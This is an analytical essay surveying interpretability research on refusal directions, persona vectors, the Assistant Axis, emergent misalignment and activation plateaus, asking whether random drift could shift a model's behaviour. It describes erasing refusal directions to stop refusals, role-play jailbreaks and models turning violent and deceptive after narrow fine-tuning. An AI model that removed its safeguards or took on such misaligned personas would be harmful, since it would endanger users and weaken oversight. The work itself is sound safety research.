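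The wording of the refusals differs more clearly. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, all of its refusals in a sample of 25 prompts cited its own limitations. Along the direction for unqualified advice, all of them cited safety or ethics. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests and asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model replied that it did not understand.

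Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of active features, to find out what the directions have in common. Steering with ten refusal-related features produced the same trade-off, while random sets of features had much weaker effects. They also listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, most associated with each of eleven kinds of refusal, and about 880 features appeared on all eleven lists.

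A behavior can depend on many features and still be controlled along one dimension. If later layers effectively add those 880 features into one refusal signal, only the weighted sum matters, and random changes to individual features mostly cancel in it. If each feature instead added a separate dimension to the target, the target would contain about 46% of a random push's length.

Erasing directions gave more mixed results. Removing one direction derived from safety prompts eliminated all of Gemma's refusals of requests for hate speech or help with crimes in the test, but 34% to 45% of its refusals unrelated to safety remained. Erasing a direction derived from a single category eliminated at most 14% of Gemma's refusals on a pooled set of harmful or otherwise unsuitable requests.

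Joad and colleagues conclude from a further test that mixing the categories yields a direction that works broadly, and they report success rates of 70% to 87% in their summary. Their appendix shows that these rates come from either the best of five random draws or a direction built from a single dataset. When they drew prompts evenly from all eleven categories, the average success rate over five draws was 35% to 46%, depending on the model. These results depend too much on the choice of prompts to establish how many dimensions refusal has, but they are evidence against a strict one-direction account.

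### Recognizing harm and acting on it

A model could fail to refuse because it doesn't recognize a request as harmful, or because it does and answers anyway. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. The harmfulness direction appears at the instruction itself, and the refusal direction appears at the tokens that follow it. Interventions showed that a model tricked into complying can still recognize the request as harmful.

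Ifebi and colleagues found a similar gap across languages. They trained simple classifiers to detect harmful requests from three models' activations. Outside the languages with the least training data, the classifiers ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 85% of the time, even in languages where the models often complied. Their explanation is that the harm signal is present, but its projection onto the refusal direction is below the threshold for triggering a refusal. They also saw few cases in which a model refused only some of the time, which fits a switch better than a gradual change.

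The format of a question can also suppress refusal. When Epifantsev and colleagues presented hazardous questions as multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B almost never refused, and the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction fell from about 0.11 to below 0.04. The model answered correctly about as often on questions it usually refused as on those it never refused. Erasing the refusal direction barely changed which answers it chose, so the direction does not seem to encode the knowledge needed to answer.

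A second direction makes the target only slightly larger. Two perpendicular directions together account for about 2.2% of a random push's length, compared with 1.6% for one. Drift along the refusal direction could make a model comply with requests it still represents as harmful, while drift along the harmfulness direction could change which requests it treats as harmful. The latter would be closer to a coherent shift, though misjudging harm doesn't imply a goal of causing it.

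### How a wider target changes the odds

The largest proposed target is a cone. According to a summary by Ifebi and colleagues, Wollschläger and colleagues argue in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) that cones with several dimensions govern refusal. Joad and colleagues add that several independent directions make up such a cone. The cone contains every combination of these directions that has no negative weights, so it contains infinitely many directions that control refusal, but it can occupy only a few of the model's thousands of dimensions.

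In a space of 4,096 dimensions, about 1.6% of a random push's length lies along a single target direction. The share is about 3.5% for a 5-dimensional target and 11% for a 50-dimensional one. A random push must therefore be about 64, 29 or 9 times as long as a push aimed straight at the target to have the same length within it. These figures overstate the chance of hitting a cone, because a push inside a cone must have a positive amount of every basic direction, and a random push is equally likely to have a positive or negative amount of each. If the basic directions are perpendicular, one random push in 32 has all positive amounts for five directions, and about one in 10¹⁵ does for fifty.

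A push outside the cone might still cause refusal if it goes far enough along any one of the basic directions. To see how much this raises the chance that accumulated drift causes refusal, suppose again that each step adds noise of size s to every coordinate and that the threshold is 10s. The table gives the chance that a free walk crosses the threshold along at least one of several perpendicular directions by the time it has moved a given total distance.

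| Directions that would each suffice | Total distance 128s (4 steps) | Total distance 320s (25 steps) | Total distance 640s (100 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 in 10 million | 5% | 32% |
| 5 | 3 in a million | 21% | 85% |
| 50 | 3 in 100,000 | 90% | almost certain |

Random drift has almost no chance of hitting even one of fifty directions if the model stops working at 128s. If the model still works at 640s, drift has a fair chance of hitting a single direction. The number of directions matters mainly between these extremes. Overlapping directions, like those for the eleven kinds of refusal, give drift fewer separate chances than the table assumes.

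The table covers drift that starts a behavior, such as refusing harmless requests. If any one of several directions can sustain refusal, drift has to move far enough down all of them to end it, so additional directions make losing refusal less likely. Gemma still refused some requests after Joad and colleagues erased the safety-derived direction, which is consistent with this redundancy.

For small pushes, the size of the cone hardly matters. Any smooth measure of refusal on a given prompt, such as the probability of a refusing answer, changes almost in proportion to the push's projection onto one direction, the measure's gradient. So each prompt has a single relevant direction for small pushes, even if many others would work at higher strength. It is uncertain how well these directions agree across prompts, but the overlap between the eleven categories suggests fairly good agreement within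 refusal, at least in models of this size.

The argument that drift would miss therefore holds even if refusal has several directions, as long as the target is small compared with the whole space. The evidence supports this weaker claim. For an average random push to match the cosine of 0.34 that harmful prompts had in Llama-3.1-8B, the target would need about 470 dimensions, and every mixture of them would have to work equally well. The eleven measured directions fill about 2.4 dimensions. The exact number of dimensions matters only if models tolerate enough random movement to give drift a realistic chance of hitting the target.

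## Directions for persona and for broad misalignment

A model that stops refusing has lost a safeguard, but its aims may be unchanged. Moving a model along a direction that controls its character comes closer to a coherent shift, because it changes the model's answers on many unrelated subjects. Researchers have found such directions for single traits, for the helpful assistant that developers train chat models to play, and for broad misalignment, in which a model gives harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions.

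### From a description of a trait to a vector

A persona vector is a difference in means, like the refusal direction, but it starts from a written description of a trait. Lambert credits the method to Chen and colleagues (2025), and *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes each step. A language model reads the description (for sycophancy, excessive agreeableness and flattery) and writes five pairs of system prompts and forty questions. One prompt in each pair tells the target model to show the trait, and the other to suppress it. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. For each layer, the vector is the model's average activation over answers given under the first kind of prompt minus its average over answers given under the second. The researchers keep the vector from the layer where steering works best and test it on the other half of the questions.

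Feng and colleagues built ten vectors, two for each of the five dimensions that psychologists commonly use to describe personality. Another model scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed each trait. At a steering strength of 2, the "careless" vector raised its trait's score from 2.8 to 96.2, and the "nervous" vector raised its score from 13.0 to 96.8. The score for self-interest, which most resembles a motive of the ten traits, rose only from 7.7 to 20.8. Feng and colleagues attribute this resistance to safety training. Alternatively, the model may have hardly acted selfishly even when prompted to, in which case the vector would contain little of the trait.

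Persona vectors are also useful without steering. According to Lambert, the projection of the activations at the last token of a prompt predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait. Developers can screen training data similarly by comparing the projection for a training answer with the projection for the model's own answers. If the training answer projects at 5 and the model's own answer at 2, training on that example would tend to move the model 3 units toward the trait. This catches harmful examples that a text-only filter would miss.

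The screening method also shows why training can shift a persona much more easily than random errors can. If a thousand examples each pull by 3 in the same direction and the pulls add, the total is 3,000. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 95. Noisy retraining would therefore shift a trait much more if the noise in the data favored that trait, even slightly, than if the noise were unbiased.

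### The space of personas

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters a model can play by having three open models take on 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. They asked 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They used a judge model to filter out answers that did not express the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role. A role could get two vectors if the model played it fully in some answers and only partly in others, so each model had 377 to 463 vectors.

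Principal component analysis showed that a few directions account for most of the differences between these vectors. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on what in a language model could count as a mind, 4 components explain 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The residual streams of these models have roughly 4,600 to 8,200 dimensions, so a push in a uniformly random direction would put only about 3% to 5% of its length into those components.

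Drift could change the persona much more if it were less evenly spread across directions. On ordinary chat, the components of persona space account for 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activations. So if drift disturbed activations mostly along the directions in which they already vary, a good part of it would change the persona. Whether drift is isotropic therefore matters more here than the exact number of components.

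The first component is very similar in all three models. Characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan are at one end, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant are at the other. The default assistant is almost at the edge of the range on this component, but somewhere in the middle on each of the next nine. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average activation of the fully played roles. At the middle layer, the cosine between this axis and the first component is above 0.71 in every model.

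Steering a model away from the assistant end makes it more likely to adopt another identity. Given a prompt to act as a debugger and state its name, the unsteered Qwen model identified itself as Qwen, a language model from Tongyi Lab. When steered away, it identified itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering produced text about praying to the god of the code. At extreme strengths, Llama and Gemma also produced mystical, theatrical prose.

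Steering a model toward the assistant end of the axis makes it substantially less likely to comply with jailbreaks. Lu and colleagues tested this with 1,100 jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Unsteered models complied 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without the jailbreak. A gentler method, activation capping, changes an activation only when its projection onto the axis falls below a set minimum, and then adds just enough of the axis to restore that minimum. With the best settings, it cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on four tests of ability.

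Lu and colleagues also describe "persona drift", in which a model moves away from the assistant end of the axis during a conversation, but this drift is not random. It happened in simulated conversations about emotional problems or the model's own nature, and hardly at all in conversations about code. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. A random walk would carry its position over from step to step, whereas the model's position mostly follows the current message. In one conversation, a few practical questions were enough to bring Qwen back from a criminal persona.

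### Narrow training and broad misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. According to Beckmann and Butlin, one of the researchers happened to ask a model trained on insecure code about its alignment, and it answered that it was misaligned. The trained GPT-4o gave violent, deceptive and anti-human answers to questions unrelated to code, but models trained on secure code did not. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports.

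Training data can cause broad misalignment even if it wasn't written to cause harm. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers caused it to a lesser degree. Zhang and colleagues note that the effect may be confounded with forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier safety training. Some of the apparent shift toward harm could therefore be a loss of that safety training.

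There is good evidence that different misaligned models have something in common. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, presented at a workshop in July 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues describe a single direction that controls misalignment in models of the Qwen2.5-14B family. They trained a model on bad medical advice until it gave misaligned answers to 18.8% of general questions. An answer counted as misaligned only if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes garbled text. To get the direction, they subtracted the model's average activations over aligned answers from its average over misaligned ones.

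Adding this vector to the original chat model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. It worked best in the middle layers and not at all in the earliest and latest ones. In another version of the same model, trained with far fewer trainable parameters, erasing one direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 11% to 1%. When a direction taken from a model trained on medical advice was erased from one trained on sports advice, misaligned answers fell from 20.2% to 4.5%, even though the second model had many more trainable parameters.

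Steering can also cause emergent misalignment without changing the steered model's weights. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a vector derived from a narrow task produces broad misalignment and more coherent answers than fine-tuning does, though the severity of the misalignment varies a lot between models.

Emergent misalignment is the closest thing in this literature to a coherent shift as defined here. The models remain fluent, and their answers change on many subjects. But most of the 18.8% model's answers were still not misaligned, so even targeted training had not replaced one consistent character with another.

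### How many entrances lead to the same behavior

One result from the same experiments doesn't fit the idea of a single misalignment direction. Training left the models' original weights fixed and adjusted only adapters, which are small additions to the network. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, computes one number from the incoming activation and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, so it acts like a steering vector whose strength varies from token to token. One such adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment, but the cosine between its vector and the main misalignment direction at the same layer was only 0.04.

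A cosine of 0.04 between two directions is small by ordinary standards, but larger than chance would usually produce in this model. Its residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.014, and 0.04 is nearly three standard deviations from zero. A random pair would have a cosine at least that large in magnitude about once in 240 tries. This is at most suggestive evidence that the directions are related, because activations are not isotropic and two unrelated vectors could share some common background.

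Soligo and colleagues tested the overlap by erasing the main direction from the adapter's vector. This removed only about 0.16% of the vector's squared length, but misalignment fell by 30%, so the small overlap has a much larger effect than its size suggests. Most of the misalignment survived, so the rest of the vector must also contribute to it. They then measured how each vector changed the activations in later layers. The changes had a cosine of up to 0.42, well above the level for random vectors, so the two vectors have similar effects in later layers even though they are almost perpendicular.

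These findings have two possible explanations, which are compatible but have different consequences for drift. The first is that both vectors contain the same effective direction along with a lot of irrelevant material. If each had a cosine of 0.2 with that direction and they shared nothing else, the cosine between them would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. To go equally far along the effective direction, a random push would then need to be about 14 times as long as either vector, but about 72 times as long as a perfectly aimed one. Comparing random noise with a published direction would exaggerate the noise's disadvantage, because the published direction is itself badly aimed.

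The other explanation is that many separate directions work, and the later layers turn them all into the same behavior. Nobody has counted these directions. If they were scattered evenly over k dimensions, two of them would typically have a cosine of about 1/√k, so a cosine of 0.04 would correspond to roughly 600 dimensions. A random push would have about a third of its length in a space that large, which would greatly weaken the argument that drift would miss. But one pair of vectors is very weak evidence for 600 dimensions. With only 25, about one pair in six would be at least this close to perpendicular, and a random push would have only 7% of its length in that space.

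Other results suggest that the misalignment involves few dimensions. Erasing the main direction at every layer removed 98% of the misalignment that the rank-1 adapter had caused, so nearly all of the effect seems to pass through that direction at some point. As with refusal, additional directions that lead to the same behavior would matter mainly if the model could tolerate large perturbations.

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) also found different directions with similar effects. They extracted the Assistant Axis in Qwen3-32B separately for 31 languages. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, while two separate English extractions had a cosine of 0.969. They then steered the model on jailbreak prompts in nine languages. Strong steering toward the assistant end cut the rate of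 harmful help from 51% to 23%, with no significant difference between using the axis of the prompt's own language and using the English one.

Steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis raised harmful help by 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis did. This difference is not negligible, since steering away from the assistant raised the rate by only about 7 points in total. All of these axes are still closely aligned for a space with thousands of dimensions. Even the Swahili axis has a cosine with the English one about 27 times the typical value for a random direction.

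In an early draft posted online, Hunter disputes that misalignment has a common core. The draft compares six vectors from misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two vectors for bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.853, but their average was at 100 degrees to the average of the vectors for profanity and malicious code. Hunter concludes that there are at least three independent kinds of misalignment. The draft is weak evidence because it also describes a dominant shared component among the same vectors. Its conclusion would also matter little for drift, since three perpendicular directions account for less than 3% of the length of a random push in that model.

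### The general and the narrow solution

Oddly, a model trained on bad medical advice can become hostile in general, when it could have learned only to give bad medical advice. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why training tends to produce the general solution. They first needed a model that had learned only the narrow solution, which was difficult to produce. After ordinary training on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. When they mixed in good advice on other subjects, the model either became broadly misaligned or hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

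The method that worked penalized changes in the model's behavior outside medicine. During training, the researchers also gave the model questions from other fields and penalized any difference between its output probabilities and those of the original chat model. The resulting model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but no misaligned answers to the general test questions. They made three pairs of general and narrow solutions, one each with a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, all at the middle layer.

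They then compared the solutions in each pair in three ways:

| Property | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Rescaled each solution to many sizes and measured its loss on the bad medical advice | The general solution reached a lower loss, usually at a smaller size |
| Robustness | Mixed in random noise perpendicular to the solution and measured how fast the loss rose | The loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level |
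| Stability | Removed the penalty from the narrow solution and continued training | The model went back to the general solution |

One possible reason for the general solution's lower loss is that it can give bad advice without first identifying a question as medical. The narrow solution has to make that identification, and when it misses a medical question, it assigns a low probability to the bad answer in the training data, which greatly increases the loss.

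Zhang and colleagues looked for other solutions by varying the schedule of the learning rate, which sets how large each training step is. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate after it had fallen, to move the model away from its current solution. No schedule led to clearly better behavior on general questions at an equal or lower training loss, and the apparent differences between runs shrank when they tested on more questions. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset, but it fits the finding that the general solution is the easier one for training to reach.

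### Easier to reach or only harder to leave

The robustness of the general solution does not show that random drift is likely to reach it. If a solution still works after a lot of noise, many settings of the network must produce it, which makes it easier to reach by chance. But the experiment compared two kinds of misaligned model only with each other, and the original chat model may be just as robust. Each test also began at the learned solution and added noise, so it measured how hard the solution is to leave rather than how likely drift is to reach it.

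Robustness to rotations of 30 or even 60 degrees makes almost no difference to the chance of reaching the solution at random. The noise test rotates a solution while keeping its length fixed, so at a noise level of 0.6 the result has a cosine of 0.8 with the original. Suppose, very generously, that any vector within 80 degrees of the general steering vector still caused misalignment. A random vector of the same length in 5,120 dimensions would fall within that range less than once in 10³⁵ tries.

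A direction's efficiency helps random drift reach misalignment more than its robustness does. If a smaller movement along the direction is enough to cause misalignment, the threshold for a random walk is lower, and halving the threshold cuts the time to reach it to about a quarter. The experiment shows only that the general misalignment solution needs less movement than the narrow one. It does not show whether that movement is small compared with the noise that would ruin the model.

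There is another reason to expect that any misalignment produced by drift would be general. Beckmann and Butlin note that an adapter can learn to add the same vector to every activation, which makes fine-tuning equivalent to steering. The part of weight noise that shifts activations the same way on all inputs could likewise change a model's behavior everywhere, if it happened to point in the right direction. The narrow solution requires a shift that occurs on medical questions but not on others, so the noise would have to match a pattern over inputs as well as a direction.

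Training reaches the general solution because every batch of bad advice pulls the model toward it. Random drift has no such pull, so it may not reach the solution even though training does so easily. The solution's robustness still matters once a model is misaligned, because moderate noise would leave it misaligned. Beckmann and Butlin also cite Ududec and colleagues (2026), who found that a model which had become "evil" during a conversation was hard to steer back. This suggests that misalignment is a basin. But Beckmann and Butlin regard the assistant as a basin too, and as the best established one. If both are hard to leave, an aligned model that drifts is likely to stay aligned for as long as it stays competent.

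### Whether a trait is a motive

All of this assumes that a persona direction changes what a model pursues, but it may change only the character the model presents, as an actor can play a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Beckmann and Butlin make the best case that it changes what the model pursues. They argue that persona vectors act as gateway features, meaning that a model's position along one direction determines which of the many lines of reasoning stored in its weights it will use. Training on insecure code cannot plausibly have taught a model evil views on medicine, politics and dinner guests, so the model must already have had those responses, and the training made them available by moving it along the persona direction.

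Steering on persona works in a band of middle layers and has essentially no effect in late ones. This supports the view that the direction selects a line of reasoning before the model begins it. If the direction only changed the style of a finished answer, steering should still work in late layers.

A study by Gilg and colleagues (2026), which Beckmann and Butlin summarize, further supports this view. It found a direction in activation space that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, activation along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. In the evil persona, activation is also high for phishing. So the persona changes something that functions like a preference, not just how the model talks about its preferences. If this holds up, it is the closest link so far between a persona direction and a motive.

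There are several reasons not to equate persona with broad misalignment. The evidence that persona vectors work comes mostly from judges scoring the model's answers to questions, such as whom it would invite to dinner. Naming Hitler shows that the model is playing a villain, but not that it would work toward a villain's goals over a long task. Models' self-reports are also a poor guide. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that these reports often differ from how the models behave, so they used scenarios instead of the usual personality questionnaire.

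Moving away from the assistant persona along the Assistant Axis makes other values possible but does not determine which ones a model adopts. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, yet a model playing the demon gave harmful answers more often. Across all roles, distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). They leave the axis's connection to preferences and values for future work, and think the assistant persona is probably not a single linear direction.

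A persona can also be shallow. Beckmann and Butlin cite Sturgeon and colleagues (2026), who found that models convincingly playing historical figures kept their internal representation of what is true largely intact, while emergent misalignment changed it more broadly. This suggests that a model steered into a role is usually acting, whereas emergent misalignment changes the model more deeply. Beckmann and Butlin also consider the objection that personas are merely personalities, which an individual can change without becoming someone else. They call this view coherent but not compulsory. But they are asking what counts as a separate mind, and a new personality could come with new aims whether or not it counts as one.

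Their own small experiments suggest that a persona depends heavily on the conversation. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as a conscious being and, without changing the text, edited the stored activations of its earlier answers to move them toward the assistant persona. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a ghost in the machine in all ten tries, while the edited model called itself a language model in all ten. So the model partly reconstructs its persona from its own past activations. A disturbance in one answer could therefore persist through the rest of a conversation, but it would not carry over to the next conversation unless it came from the weights.

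To show that a direction controls a motive, an experiment would have to steer a model during multi-step tasks and check whether it pursues the same new goal in different ways, including when nobody asks about its character. Without that evidence, we can't assume that a random push that reaches a persona direction has changed the model's aims. The chance of hitting such a direction is better interpreted as the chance that the model takes on a new character, which may not be enough to give it a new motive.

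## Small random changes to activations that the network absorbs

To judge whether drift would change a behavior, we need to know how a network responds to random changes in its activations. Turner and colleagues tested this in 2023 as a control for their steering vectors. They used GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with only 1.5 billion weights, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

One experiment added Gaussian noise to a model's activations at layer 20. The noise had the same length as a steering vector for anger, made by subtracting the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger". It had little visible effect. With or without it, the model continued "I think you're" with "right. I'm just not sure how to".

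However, the anger vector makes the model's text angry at ten times this length, so the fair comparison is with a random vector of the same length. That random vector visibly changed the output, although the text remained about as coherent as before. It is nearly ten times as long as the activation it is added to.

In GPT-2-XL's 1,600-dimensional residual stream, a random vector typically has only 1/40 of its length along the anger direction, so it isn't surprising that the longer random vector didn't make the text angry. It is more surprising that the text stayed coherent. One likely reason is that the method changes only the first few token positions, so the later ones still start from normal activations.

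Over dozens of prompts, however, the random vector changed next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. The model resisted noise only in the sense that the changes to its output had no theme a reader would notice.

### Activation plateaus

Researchers have since found that as they push an activation further in some direction, the output hardly changes at first, then changes quickly beyond a certain distance. The range where it hardly changes is called an activation plateau.

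In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually moved activations from those of one prompt to those of another. They found large plateaus where the output stays nearly the same, separated by boundaries where small changes alter it greatly. Untrained networks have no such plateaus, and the boundaries become sharper with more training and in larger models. Dissimilar prompts lie on different plateaus. A path between two prompts usually crosses only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates change sign along the way.

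On a plateau, each small change to the weights has almost no effect by itself because later layers absorb the disturbance each time the model runs. But the changes still accumulate in the weights, and their sum can cross a boundary. Unlike the restoring pull in the random-walk models, a plateau doesn't remove any of this drift. Drift could therefore go unnoticed for a long time and then change the output abruptly.

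On these maps, the region beyond a boundary corresponds to a different kind of prompt. If a change pushed the activations across that boundary, the model would probably respond as if it had been given a different prompt. This would be a mistake about the input rather than a new motive.

### Testing for privileged directions

A plateau may be narrower in some directions than in others. A theoretical reason to expect this comes from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Each active feature then leaks slightly onto many others. To compute with these features, the network has to suppress the small, spurious signals while letting real ones through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction and test for it in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction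 in LLMs* (June 2026).

They rotated activations toward a chosen direction instead of adding a vector, so the length of the activation stayed the same. If a is the activation and d a unit vector perpendicular to it, a rotation by the angle α gives cos(α)·a + sin(α)·‖a‖·d. This separates the effect of direction from the effect of length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) gives some support for this approach. In seven models, simple classifiers detected concepts such as sentiment and toxicity about as well from activations rescaled to length 1 as from the originals, and did little better than chance from the length alone. Length still affected how fluent the text was under strong steering.

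Drift adds a vector to an activation, which rotates and lengthens it. A random vector half as long as the activation rotates it by about 27 degrees and lengthens it by about 12%. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also repeated their test with added vectors, and the main result held.

The standard version of the test rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short pieces of web text. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this movement exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half of the largest movement that both directions could produce on their own.

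They then rotated toward mixtures of the two directions. Suppose the plateau breaks at a distance A along the first direction alone and at B along the second alone, and that for some mixture it breaks at x along the first and y along the second. (For rotations, these distances are proportional to the sine of the angle.) They fitted the exponent p in the equation

(x/A)ᵖ + (y/B)ᵖ = 1.

If A and B are equal and p is 2, the boundary is a circle, so only the total size of the push matters. As p increases, the boundary approaches a square. With a square boundary, the plateau breaks only once the push has gone the full distance along one of the two directions, so an even mixture has to be 1.41 times as long as a push along one direction to break it. At p = 2.3, it has to be only 1.05 times as long.

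The table shows the fitted exponents for Gemma-2-9B. The first three kinds of direction are candidates for features the model uses, and the rest are controls.

| Kind of direction | How it was made | Mean p (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Difference in means between prompts that differ in one concept | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder | Most active features of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) |
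| MELBO | Search for the direction that most changes later activations | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) |
| Random difference | Average of 30 differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) |
| Principal component | Direction of large variance among activations | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) |
| Random | Isotropic | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) |

The median p was 2.30 for contrastive directions, which included 14 concepts, such as refusal, honesty and gender, along with 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated these directions toward random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The mean p for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the researchers changed the layers, the measure of response or the source of the text, and when they tested five other models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and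 Yi-1.5-9B).

There is good evidence that these networks treat some directions differently from mixtures of them, but the evidence for error correction is weaker. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus could instead come from broad basins of attraction, or from a mechanism that returns activations to a surface where they normally lie. In preliminary experiments, they also found directions with a high exponent that did not otherwise behave like features.

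### What the exponent means for drift

A random push is a mixture of a great many directions, so an exponent above 2 weakens it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the response to a push v as

R(v) = F(Σ wᵢ |fᵢ·v|ᵖ),

where each fᵢ is a feature direction, wᵢ is the network's sensitivity to it, and F is some function of the sum. Suppose a push of length L spreads evenly over n perpendicular features, all with a sensitivity of 1. Its projection onto each is L/√n, so the sum is n × (L/√n)ᵖ, or Lᵖ × n^(1 − p/2). The same push along a single feature would give Lᵖ. With n = 100 and p = 2.3, spreading the push multiplies the sum by 100^(−0.15), or about 0.5.

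This factor applies to the sum inside F, not to the response itself. Near the edge of the plateau, where F rises steeply, halving the sum could decide whether the output changes at all. It is easier to interpret the length at which a push breaks the plateau. An evenly spread push has to be n^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a push along one feature:

| Exponent p | 2 features | 100 features | 4,096 features |
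|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 | 1.35 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Without limit | 1.41 | 10 | 64 |

The damping is therefore modest. At the measured exponent, a push spread over 100 features has to be only about a third longer than a push along one feature to leave the plateau. Random pushes would be as harmless as their small projection onto any one feature suggests only if the exponent were very large.

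The true exponent may be higher than 2.3, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. To check this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a small artificial network whose features are known. Each hidden unit applies the function tanh³, which nearly erases weak inputs (an input of 0.1 becomes 0.001, while an input of 1 becomes 0.44). The fitted exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true features, and between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The lower range is similar to the result in language models.

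But measurements on the same network suggest that the formula overstates how much a fully random push is damped. In a version with 8,192 features, the plateau ended at a distance of about 4.2 along a single feature and 4.70 along an even mixture of two. These distances fit the network's exponent of 2.91, which implies that the plateau should extend roughly four times as far for a push spread over all 8,192 features as for a push along one. The measured distance for random directions was 5.93, only 1.4 times as far as for one feature.

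The formula has other limitations. Its exponents come from pairs of directions, mostly at an early layer, and for a pair, p = 2 and p = 2.3 give distances that differ by only about 5%. Applying the formula to a hundred or more features is a large extrapolation. Sensitivity also varies between directions, by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure, and the fit removes these differences by design. In superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so a random push overlaps slightly with all the extra features, which offsets some of the damping.

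These results mostly support the view that random drift would miss a behavioral direction. Suppose a behavior switches at about the distance where a push along its direction breaks the plateau. In 4,096 dimensions, a random push typically has to be 64 times as long to move the activations that far along the direction. But at an exponent of 2.3, a random push only 1.7 times as long breaks the plateau, so the model's output would begin to change in unrelated ways long before the behavior switched. The argument is not conclusive, because a model that has left its plateau may still be competent. GPT-2-XL, for example, continued to write coherent text under a very large random vector.

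*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a much larger difference between the effects of random and feature directions. Strongly amplifying a set of features together in a Gemma model produced degenerate text in 58.3% of outputs, while random directions at the same magnitude did so in only 1.7%. This is consistent with the modest damping if text breaks down abruptly beyond some distance, since a small difference in that distance can then produce very different failure rates at a fixed magnitude. The result does show that damage from steering can be a poor guide to damage from noise.

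### How much of a random push the output registers

Many directions may hardly affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, estimate that 86% to 94% of a random perturbation falls in the null space of activation space, the set of directions along which a small push leaves the output unchanged. Adding any amount of such a direction to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same effect, so the real vector cannot be identified from behavior alone.

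Venkatesh and Kurapath count only about 60 active dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. If they were right and a behavioral direction lay among those 60, the sideways movement that could do damage would be only about 8 times as large as the movement along the direction, instead of 64 times. That would support the argument that random drift can hit a behavioral direction, which requires most of the sideways movement to be harmless.

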